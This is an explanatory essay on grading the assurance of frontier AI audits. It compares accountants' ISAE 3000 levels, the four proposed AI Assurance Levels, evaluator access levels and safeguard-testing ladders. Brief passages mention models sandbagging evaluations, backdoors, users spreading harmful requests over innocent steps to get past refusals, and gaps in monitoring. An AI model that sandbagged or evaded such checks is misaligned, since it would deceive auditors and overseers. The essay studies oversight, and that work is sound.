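# Assurance levels for audits of frontier AI models, and whether they stay valid from one release to the next

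## What an assurance level says about an audit

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Accountants who check company reports use two, limited assurance and reasonable assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four for audits of companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at or near the current best. The grade applies to the audit, not the model, so if an auditor is very sure that one model is dangerous but much less sure that another is harmless, the audit of the dangerous model would carry the higher level.

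People outside the companies want audits because they can see so little themselves. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside testing relies on public information and public products. When a developer gives testers more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The developer's own testers see more, but their employer has a commercial interest in releasing the product. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes a related argument for outside checkers, that many firms lack the skills to check AI systems in house.

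Audits are graded because greater confidence takes more time and money. A firm that wants a model to help draft emails can probably accept a shallow audit, but an electricity grid operator that wants to connect the same model to its control room needs a deeper one. Without a grade on the report, neither buyer can easily tell how thorough the audit was.

### From a claim to a graded finding

Brundage and colleagues offer workable definitions of four terms that are easily confused. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as giving a model a set of hacking exercises. Verification means confirming that a particular statement is true, for example that the developer ran those exercises on the same version that it released. Assessment is a loose term for either activity or both, however casual. An audit is a systematic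 examination in which an independent party checks claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A developer's own staff can run excellent evaluations, but they can't perform an audit of this kind because they aren't independent. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, makes much the same distinction for company directors, and reserves "assurance" for the formal conclusion that the auditor gives to outsiders.

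Suppose a developer is about to release a model and states that it cannot reliably help anyone with a novel cyberattack. This statement is the claim, and it can't be tested until "reliably" and "novel" are defined. A criterion is a requirement, fixed before the audit, that settles what evidence is enough. In this case, using invented numbers, the criterion might be that the model completes no more than two of fifty unpublished intrusion tasks when expert testers get ten tries at each with the safety filters off. The evidence is what the auditor collects to compare with the criterion, such as transcripts of the attempts, records of which version answered, and interviews with the people who ran the developer's own tests.

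The finding is the auditor's conclusion about this claim for one stated version and configuration of the model. The configuration is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour in use, such as the system prompt, filters, tools and memory. The assurance level comes last and grades the finding.

Brundage and colleagues give a sample finding for their lowest assurance level. After three weeks of testing through an API (the interface through which other software sends a model inputs and gets outputs back), the auditors report no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The strength of that finding depends on how likely the auditors' methods were to detect the capability. One team's methods might expose a real capability nine times in ten and another's only three times in ten, yet both teams would report the same thing when they found nothing. The assurance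 level is meant to help readers distinguish between the two reports.

The paper defines an assurance level in two slightly different ways. In the main text it is the auditor's confidence, while in the glossary it is the confidence a sceptical third party can have, given the audit's access, evidence and methods. The glossary version seems better to me for both auditors and outsiders, because an auditor can feel sure for bad reasons, and an outsider can examine the audit's methods but not how sure the auditor feels.

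Developers often give an argument for the claim being audited. This may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through one whose top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. An auditor can examine each sub-claim, and also whether the two together support the top claim.

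Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from the confidence in it. The claim is "sunny all day tomorrow", and the confidence comes from how often the forecaster is right, in this case 19 times in 20. They also show that confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. In a fragment of the cyber case with seven necessary, independent components, 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They note that other structures, such as several separate arguments for the same claim, might do better.

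A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. "No cyber risk" is very hard to support, while "the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage" is easier. Readers therefore learn little from a high assurance level unless they also check the claim it applies to.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The accountants' two levels come from ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Auditors already use it for sustainability reports. Legara says it is the natural standard for AI assurance too, though she concedes that the AI-specific methods are still maturing.

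The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), which reproduces the international text, defines both reasonable and limited assurance in terms of "engagement risk". This is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination contains a material misstatement, roughly one big enough to matter to its readers. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

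For the cyberattack claim, engagement risk has three parts: the claim may be false, the developer's internal checks may miss the error, and the auditor's procedures may miss it too. The auditor directly influences only the third part, which accountants call detection risk. Engagement risk covers only cases where the claim is false, so it excludes false alarms.

The two levels also differ in how the auditor words the conclusion, a difference a hurried reader can miss. Reasonable assurance takes a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". Limited assurance takes a negative form: the auditor reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of that law. In the running example, the auditor would give a positive conclusion by saying that, in their opinion, the developer's statement about cyberattacks is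 fairly stated against the criteria, and a negative one by saying that nothing in three weeks of testing led them to think the statement false.

ISAE 3000 partly protects against that misreading. A limited assurance report must summarise the work behind it and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Auditors also may not convey a conclusion by a symbol without a written report, which would matter for any plan to put an assurance badge on a model's web page.

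Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the work they require as well as in their wording. Auditors giving limited assurance may rely more on questions to staff and broad comparisons of figures, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of internal controls. For reasonable assurance, they must find out how the relevant controls work and test them wherever the conclusion depends on them. Even under limited assurance, an auditor who finds a sign of material misstatement must investigate until they can determine whether there is one. The lower level doesn't justify vaguer criteria either, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

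The standard gives no number for the confidence each label stands for, and its explanatory notes describe the level of assurance as not ordinarily open to quantification. Barrett and colleagues, working from an engineering perspective, also found it hard to put numbers on confidence. Limited assurance covers a wide band, from just above trivial to just below reasonable. Reasonable assurance is less than absolute, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The two labels rank the levels and attach some duties to each, but confidence can still vary widely within limited assurance, where much present-day testing of AI would fall.

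ISAE 3000 lets auditors use both levels in one report by giving separate conclusions on separate aspects. An AI auditor might therefore offer reasonable assurance that a developer followed its release procedure but only limited assurance about what the model can do in a cyberattack, a difference that a single grade for the whole company would hide.

### Danger, security and access are separate grades

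Developers already publish their own grades, most of which are risk tiers that rate how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two tiers, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on a few areas of capability, called Tracked Categories, which include biological and chemical capability. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are similar, since both link the danger of a capability to the safeguards the developer should have around it.

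A developer can place a model in a higher tier because it is unsure what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the preceding days. Treating such a model as Critical is a precaution, but the tier would be the same if a year of outside testing had proved the capability, so the tier alone does not show how strong the evidence is. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a related complaint, that the framework contained so little about level of assurance that it did not seem like much of a commitment.

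An audit can therefore have a high or low assurance level whether its findings about safety are good or bad. If auditors spend a year inside a company, with full access, and watch its model break into one test network after another, their finding that the model is dangerous deserves high assurance. A tester who spends two days with a small translation model and finds nothing alarming has done a low-assurance audit, even though the model may well be harmless. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. But they mostly use favourable examples, because companies will often get the chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. If they are right, readers will often see high levels next to good news and be tempted to treat the level as a safety score.

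Risk is a legitimate factor in deciding how much assurance to ask for. Under ISAE 3000, the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion, the more assurance users need for the conclusion to be meaningful to them. A Critical tier is therefore a good reason to demand a thorough audit, but it is not evidence that one has taken place.

Security levels, unlike assurance levels, grade how capable a thief or saboteur a developer's defences could withstand. These defences often protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. An auditor can test a developer's claim that it meets a given security level, and the auditor's finding then has its own assurance level.

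Access levels describe how much the auditor can see. With black-box access, auditors can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the model. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access gives full visibility, including the weights, architecture and training data. The boundaries vary slightly even within Brundage and colleagues' paper. Its glossary counts logits (the raw scores that a model converts into output probabilities) as grey-box material, but its description of the lowest assurance level lists them alongside black-box access.

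Deeper access generally permits more assurance but doesn't guarantee it. An auditor who has the weights for two days and doesn't know how to examine them will learn very little. For some claims, access to the weights doesn't help. To check whether managers followed the release procedure, for example, an auditor needs documents and interviews.

### How a finding goes out of date

Every conclusion under ISAE 3000 is dated. When auditors report on a process, they ordinarily cover only the period they examined and do not conclude whether the process will keep working. They have no duty to carry out further procedures after the report date, but they must respond if they learn of facts that might have changed the report. This works well enough for annual company reports, because each year's report gets its own audit. AI systems change faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion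 may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Suppose the auditor in the running example finished in March, and in May the developer releases a stronger successor that can also run code on its own. It is tempting to ask whether the March audit is "still valid", but that runs together three questions with different answers:

- Does the finding still hold for the new release? The auditor tested one version in one configuration, and both have changed.
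- Do the criteria of the level still deliver the confidence they promise? Three weeks of black-box testing may have been a fair search of the March model and a poor one of a successor whose abilities are harder to bring out.
- Is the required level still high enough? Limited assurance may have been adequate when a missed capability would have meant a nuisance, and inadequate once it could mean a serious attack.

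A new audit in May, using the same methods at the same level, would resolve the first of these but not the other two.

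## The four AI Assurance Levels proposed in 2026

Brundage and colleagues keep the accountants' two levels and add two more above them. Their AI Assurance Level 1, or AAL-1, is limited assurance. They call AAL-2 "moderate" assurance, and their glossary equates it with the accountants' reasonable assurance. AAL-3 is high assurance and AAL-4 is very high assurance. Auditing has no settled meaning for "very high", so they took the idea from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side has to allow for the other cheating whenever it can. (The same initials also stand for Authenticator Assurance Levels, a different scheme.)

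The levels were introduced alongside the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit think tank that launched in January 2026. Its director, Miles Brundage, previously led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) counts 47 co-authors on the founding paper. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. The donors included the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an underwriting standard for AI, and employees of leading AI companies.

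AVERI exists to promote auditing, and insurers stand to gain from it because audits would give them data for pricing AI risks. These interests are reasons for some caution about the cost and readiness estimates, since an advocate of auditing would like it to look affordable and achievable soon. They don't count against the definitions of the levels, which readers can judge for themselves.

### What the auditor still takes on trust

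At every level the auditor leaves some of the company's statements unchecked, and the levels differ mainly in which ones. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find honest mistakes and sloppiness, but they will probably miss fraud. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they also look for fraud, so they can't assume that the company is telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues borrow this distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing, and note that financial audits have a weak record of catching fraud.

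The table condenses their descriptions. In it, red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. Compute accounting tracks how a company used its computing power. Hardware attestation is a signed record that a chip produces of its own identity and settings.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
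|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a small number of months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text and logits; option to switch safety classifiers off | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; compute records; option to remove all safeguards | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs and compute accounts | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; weights, training data and live configurations |
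| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, written statements, some internal documents, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Any system, process, decision or relevant person | Full access for several separately chosen teams; short-notice site inspections |
| Methods | Private test suites; limited red-teaming; document review | Repeats of some internal evaluations; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance; matching of tested and deployed models | Automated monitoring; research into model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destructive tests on hardware samples; whistleblower bounties; attacks on the verification tools |
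| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, under an oversight body | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API testing gave no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the internal capability evaluations, and the company followed its release gate | The auditors can see all major training runs, and compute accounts show no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Hardware and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for evasion |
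| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs and hidden systems without safeguards |
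| Can't detect | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supply chains | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
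| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Available already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

To check the developer's claim about cyberattacks, auditors at AAL-1 run their own unpublished tests, so they don't have to rely on the developer's scores. They still have to trust that the model behind the API is the one customers will get, that the developer has no stronger model it hasn't mentioned, and that staff follow the written release procedure. Under some standards in other fields, this wouldn't count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that, but include AAL-1 because it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment.

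The Decoder describes AAL-1 as roughly the current state of outside testing, which seems too generous. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that evaluators rarely if ever saw a model's intermediate reasoning and often had days rather than weeks to do their testing. An AAL-1 auditor would see the reasoning, test several versions of the model and be able to switch off its safety classifiers. A few recent pilots probably meet that standard, but ordinary outside testing does not.

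At AAL-2, auditors use the developer's documents to decide where to look, then base their conclusions mainly on what they find themselves. They would repeat some of the developer's reported hacking tests to see whether they get similar scores. They would also read the records of who approved the release and ask people in several departments whether the approval followed the policy. They still assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so a developer that prepared a separate set of false logs for them might well pass.

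At AAL-3 the auditors no longer rely on the developer to list its own models. They subtract the declared uses of computing power from the developer's total, and a large remainder could be an undisclosed training run. Everything in the company is in scope unless someone can justify an exception. Monitoring continues for years, and the certificate loses its grade when a material change occurs. The auditors still have to trust the monitoring equipment, and outsiders have to trust that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

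AAL-4 is meant for cases where neither party would accept the other's word or hardware, such as an agreement between the United States and China on baseline AI safety. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers check the same facts, inspectors arrive at data centres at short notice, and specialists take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The parties still rely on cryptography that could turn out to have a flaw.

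The ordering works well for deception by the company, but the model may also deceive. A model may sandbag, or deliberately do worse in a test than it could. The developer may not know this, so an honest company could pass on a false claim about cyberattacks. Auditors at AAL-1 would probably miss sandbagging, while at AAL-2 they investigate it with partial access to the model's internals. An auditor with every reason to trust the company could therefore still need AAL-2 methods or better, which the question "how much of the company's word do you accept?" doesn't really capture.

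### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, and AVERI has continued to argue for this. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed its case for auditing organisations rather than single models on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in April 2026. The concern is that an auditor may examine one part correctly but draw a wrong conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues' paper calls an abstraction error. The paper describes four kinds of abstraction error. It doesn't state which kinds an auditor can rule out at each level, though its descriptions of the levels imply most of the answer.

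Developers rarely have just one model. They keep saved versions from different stages of training, research models that only staff use, preview builds for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor correctly finds the flagship product well controlled, but a riskier system elsewhere in the company goes unexamined. At AAL-1, auditors knowingly accept this risk because they examine only one system. At AAL-2, they examine more of the company but can still miss whatever lies outside their sample. They would need AAL-3 to find a major model that the company had hidden, and AAL-4 to find smaller hidden ones.

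Configuration drift can happen even if the model never changes. A developer may connect a new tool, relax a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times, so that the product in use is no longer the one the auditor tested. An AAL-2 auditor checks for this by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. But these signatures reveal little about the rest of the configuration, and Brundage and colleagues report that there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect changes to system prompts or classifiers. AAL-2 can therefore rule out some drift, mainly a swap of the model itself, but leaves many smaller changes for AAL-3's continuous monitoring to catch.

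Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but help with the same project when software gives it one innocent-looking step at a time. Researchers have shown that users can spread such steps over several accounts, and people have since been found doing so. Judging the parts separately can also overstate the risk, since strong controls may keep it low even when the model has alarming abilities. An AAL-1 auditor can avoid the crudest version of this mistake, which is to test the model without its safeguards and treat the results as findings about the product. AAL-2 auditors look at more of the safeguards around the model and across the platform. It's less clear that the higher levels solve the problem, because even a completely open company couldn't show its auditors every combination in which people will use its models. Years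 of monitoring would at least let AAL-3 auditors see some of those combinations as they occur.

The last kind concerns security. A developer may protect its public API well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store the model's weights somewhere much less secure. An auditor who tests only the public API will overrate the company's security. Brundage and colleagues call this error boundary mismatch. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the API's filters, and they report that at least two frontier developers have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft. AAL-1 does little about boundary mismatch. At AAL-2, auditors can detect failures of basic security controls, and at AAL-3 they directly verify every material part of the company's security procedures. Companies often hire security testers separately, so the lead auditor also needs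 to see those testers' findings.

Brundage and colleagues say that these errors are not rare. They infer this mostly from how AI companies work, and they have no collection of failed audits to cite, since audits of the kind they propose barely exist. The argument is still fairly persuasive for portfolio blindness and configuration drift, because nobody disputes that developers run many models and change their settings often.

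### Costs, dates and the recommended levels

Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates in the table "with very high uncertainty". The estimate for both AAL-3 and AAL-4 is several million dollars a year, although AAL-4 adds extra audit teams, site inspections and the destruction of hardware samples. The AAL-4 estimate is therefore probably the least reliable. Automation could lower all the costs over time, but they may not fall if auditors respond to higher stakes by spending more on computing power for their tests.

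AAL-1 may not be cheaper than AAL-2 for a company that releases several models a year, unless its auditors can reuse some of their earlier work. Each AAL-1 audit covers one system, and its conclusions have what the paper calls "a short half-life". A developer that paid full price to have four major releases audited at AAL-1 in a year would spend between $1.2 million and $2.4 million, which is more than the starting price of AAL-2. It would also learn less about its own release procedure, because AAL-1 auditors mostly read about the procedure, while AAL-2 auditors examine how it works in practice.

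The field is short of staff as well as money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to this kind of testing employ only a few hundred people in total. METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the field couldn't meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest levels at once, but could probably cover the lower levels widely by drawing on academics and existing audit firms.

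In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Their forecast readiness dates for both levels depend on significant investment starting soon after that month. By October 2026, the forecast date for AAL-2 had passed and the earliest date for AAL-3 was a few months away.

The largest technical obstacle is the "completeness problem". For an audit to reach AAL-3, auditors must be confident that the company has left out nothing important, and it's much harder to show that no hidden model exists than to test a model the company provides. A person can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Financial rewards for whistleblowers and better accounting of computing power would help, including "proof of training" methods that link a finished model to the computation that produced it.

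Another obstacle is secrecy, because the evidence that would convince outsiders is often what a company most wants to protect, or is mixed up with it. One answer is to let auditors work inside the company under strict vetting, much as some banking and nuclear regulators place their own inspectors on site. Another is to run the tests inside secure hardware, so that the developer doesn't see the questions and the auditor doesn't see the model's weights. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

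In August 2026 MINT Research described a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, and quoted Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". With that protection, an auditor no longer has to trust the company not to train its next model on the questions. But the method doesn't help with completeness, because the company still chooses which model to put into the secure hardware.

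For now, Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time.

Both cut-offs depend on a company's position relative to its competitors, and only indirectly on how dangerous its models are. If the leading developer releases a much more dangerous successor, the recommended level stays at AAL-2 because the company was already in the top group. A model whose capabilities haven't changed can also drop out of the recommendation once the rest of the field has moved more than a year ahead. Brundage and colleagues say that scrutiny should rise as capabilities improve, and that some future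 systems will merit the highest levels. But they leave it to later research and new institutions to decide when, so their present recommendation doesn't specify when AAL-2 is no longer enough.

### Grading three weeks with the weights

The four levels differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditors can see, which methods they use, how much of the company they cover, and how independent they are. In the table, all five rise together, but a real audit could reach a high level on some and only a low level on others.

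Suppose a developer gives a skilled team access to a model's weights for three weeks, and the team examines only that model. The audit looks like AAL-3 in its access but AAL-1 in its duration and scope. The paper has no explicit rule for mixed cases, but its summary of AAL-2 requires, "at a minimum", months of work, extensive internal documentation, some continuous monitoring and interviews across several functions. On a strict reading, the audit is AAL-1, the same level as a three-week audit through an API.

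Whether that grade is fair depends on the claim, and for the claim about cyberattacks it seems too low. With the weights, the team could train the model further on hacking tasks to see what abilities emerge, and could search the model's internals for signs of sandbagging. They might well find more in three weeks than another team would in six months with an API, but readers couldn't tell that from the AAL-1 label.

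For a claim about the whole company, AAL-1 seems about right. The team knows one model very well but hasn't checked whether there are others, whether the release procedure works in practice, or how safely the company stores the weights it lent out. A claim this broad is only as well supported as the audit's weakest dimension, so it makes sense to grade the audit by that dimension. This is also the best defence of using a single scale, because Brundage and colleagues designed the levels mainly for conclusions about companies.

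Still, much of the current demand for outside testing concerns particular models. If these tests are graded by their weakest dimension, a developer that takes on the real security risk of offering its weights for a short audit gets no better grade than one that offers an API. Averaging the dimensions would be worse, because a company could then make up for poor access by giving auditors more time, even though a year of black-box testing and friendly interviews is not equivalent to a few months of grey-box work.

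The example conclusions show the same difficulty, because each level's example makes a different claim rather than the same claim with more confidence. The AAL-1 example is about what a model can do, the AAL-2 example is about whether a company ran its evaluations and followed its own release gate, the AAL-3 example is about hidden training runs, and the AAL-4 example is about limits on fine-tuning. An AAL-2 auditor could honestly confirm that the developer's cyber evaluations were reproducible, even if those evaluations were too weak to reveal a dangerous capability.

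A detailed report would clear up most of this. Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to state its scope, its exclusions and the reasoning behind each conclusion, so anyone who read it in full would learn that the team had the weights for three weeks. Under their proposal, though, the full report goes to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The members of the public who depend most on the grade would be the least able to see what went into it. Adding a line on access and duration to the summary would take almost no work, and neither would grading each conclusion separately, which ISAE 3000 already allows.

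### Names before criteria

The boundaries between the levels are loose. An AAL-1 audit can last up to "a small number of months" and an AAL-2 audit takes at least "months", so three months would fit either. The descriptions depend on words such as "limited" and "extensive" without giving thresholds. No level comes with an estimate of how often its auditors would miss a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and hope that a future oversight body will specify them more rigorously. Their model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

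They report a second gap in that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently granular set of criteria for companies to meet in an audit. Closing one gap would not close the other. Even if someone fixed exactly what work AAL-2 requires, down to the number of interviews, auditors would still lack an agreed test of whether a model's cyber capabilities were acceptable. Agreed tests would not settle how thorough an AAL-2 audit has to be.

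Brundage and colleagues published the four levels before either gap had closed because they want to give a young field an initial vocabulary, which people can adapt to their own circumstances. They worry that detailed rules would lock in immature methods. They prefer to keep the goals stable and let the practices change, because traditional standards take years to revise while AI capabilities can change within months. They also expect early habits to shape what later laws can realistically require, which is a reason to start before the details are ready. It's also hard to know how many interviews or test runs an AAL-2 audit needs until somebody has done a few, which supports their call for early pilots of the higher levels.

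The levels could become contractual requirements before their meanings are fixed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that government purchasing rules require audits at a specified level of assurance, especially for health and defence. If a ministry put "AAL-2" into a contract today, the developer and its auditor would have to decide between themselves what counted as extensive documentation and how many months were enough. The developer may also be paying the auditor, because the levels don't require the money to come from elsewhere until AAL-3.

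## Other ways to grade an audit: by access, by control and by rating rule

An AAL grade sums up a whole audit, which is partly why its boundaries are hard to define. Other schemes grade something narrower, such as what a developer lets outside testers see or how well a single safeguard has been tested. None grades quite the same thing as AAL, though some of the labels look confusingly similar.

### Access levels and the wording of the EU Code

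Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to fill this gap. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

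At AL1, evaluators have black-box access. They can read the model's reasoning, try versions saved at different points in training, use a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and turn off the safety filters. The developer gives them the system prompt, a list of the model's tools and permissions, an outline of the training data, details of the safeguards, and a statement about its own test results.

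AL2 is grey-box access. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and read log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each word. These let evaluators estimate directly how likely an answer is, so they need fewer repeated samples. The developer also explains its own test methods in detail and shares the settings it uses to run the model. AL2 is the same as AL1 on training data, safeguards and minimum time.

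AL3 gives evaluators white-box access, which lets them view and change the model's internal states. They also get a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports and transcripts.

The Code accepts three standards of "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They base this largely on what companies had already done by January 2026. They found that black-box access before release was common and that some developers had offered fine-tuning or log-probabilities, but found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. They concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that companies may give more access than they disclose. They also warn that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance.

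White-box access would no longer count as more innovative than the state of the art if several developers started to offer it. Charnock and colleagues expect to adjust their levels as practice changes. Keeping the levels fixed and revising only how they correspond to the Code would probably be better, because a contract that named AL2 would then still require the same access in two years.

AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires longer. That's demanding for AL1, which the paper elsewhere describes as giving evaluators "minimal time". Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so their tests wouldn't reach AL1, the scheme's lowest level.

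Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. On a strict reading, a developer that shared its model's weights but kept the system prompt secret would reach no level. The three-week audit described in the previous section, which had access to the weights, would also reach no level because it lasted only 15 business days. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, someone who has the full training data but only black-box access may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

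### A ladder for one safeguard

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a ladder for a single control, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. R-BED stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system. The ladder has four levels:

- **L0, Present:** the filter exists and someone has recorded it.
- **L1, Designed:** someone has reviewed the design and confirmed that the filter works outside the model's own judgement, that the model can't get round it, and that it fails safely.
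- **L2, Observed:** someone has tested the filter under realistic attack, and the results meet thresholds fixed in advance.
- **L3, Verified:** an independent party has verified the evidence that the filter works.

To reach L2, a filter needs more than a clean test record. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get past it and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It takes 29 failed attempts to show that fewer than 10% would succeed, 299 to show that fewer than 1% would, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The formula assumes that the attempts resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers learn from their failures.

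Srivastava applies similar reasoning to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to force a refund above the permitted limit, and the control stops every attempt. But the upper bound on the attempts' success rate, calculated with a slightly stricter formula, is 13.7%. That is above the 10% threshold, so the claim that the control works remains "Unresolved". After a new control stops all 60 attempts in another test, the bound falls to 6.0% and the claim is supported.

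A separate scale describes who produced the evidence. I0 means the team that built or runs the system, and I1 means a separate team that reports to the same managers. I2 is an independent function inside the organisation, and I3 is an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. Separating the scales is useful because a careful in-house team can produce stronger evidence than a rushed outsider. They still overlap at L3, which requires verification at I2 or I3, so a team that tests its own filter can't get it above L2, however good the tests are.

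An auditor who is paid by the developer and hopes to be hired again is hard to place on this scale. I2 is wrong because the auditor is outside the company, but I3 is doubtful because the auditor has a commercial reason to keep the client happy. Many audits of AI companies would probably be hard to place for the same reason.

R-BED has not yet been tested empirically, as Srivastava acknowledges, and the ladder is one of its newer proposals. Its main attraction for AI auditing is that it exposes a common weakness in safety claims, where a developer can list a dozen safeguards without showing that any of them works.

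### Four grades for a whole system

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, rate an entire AI system, from the first decision about its purpose to monitoring after release. They use "assurance" for work that examines both how people built a system and how it performs, and "audit" for a check of the results, usually after release.

Assessors interview everyone from senior leaders to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then score each part of each stage twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. Finally, they give the whole system one of four grades:

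1. The assessors had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there isn't enough evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The Basic scores define the baseline, and the two higher scores define best practice. On a strict reading, the weakest stage sets the overall grade. A system that is Industry-Leading in six stages and Lagging in monitoring would get grade 2, because it misses the baseline in one stage. If the scores were numbered from one to four and averaged, the same system would get about 3.6, which would hide its inadequate monitoring.

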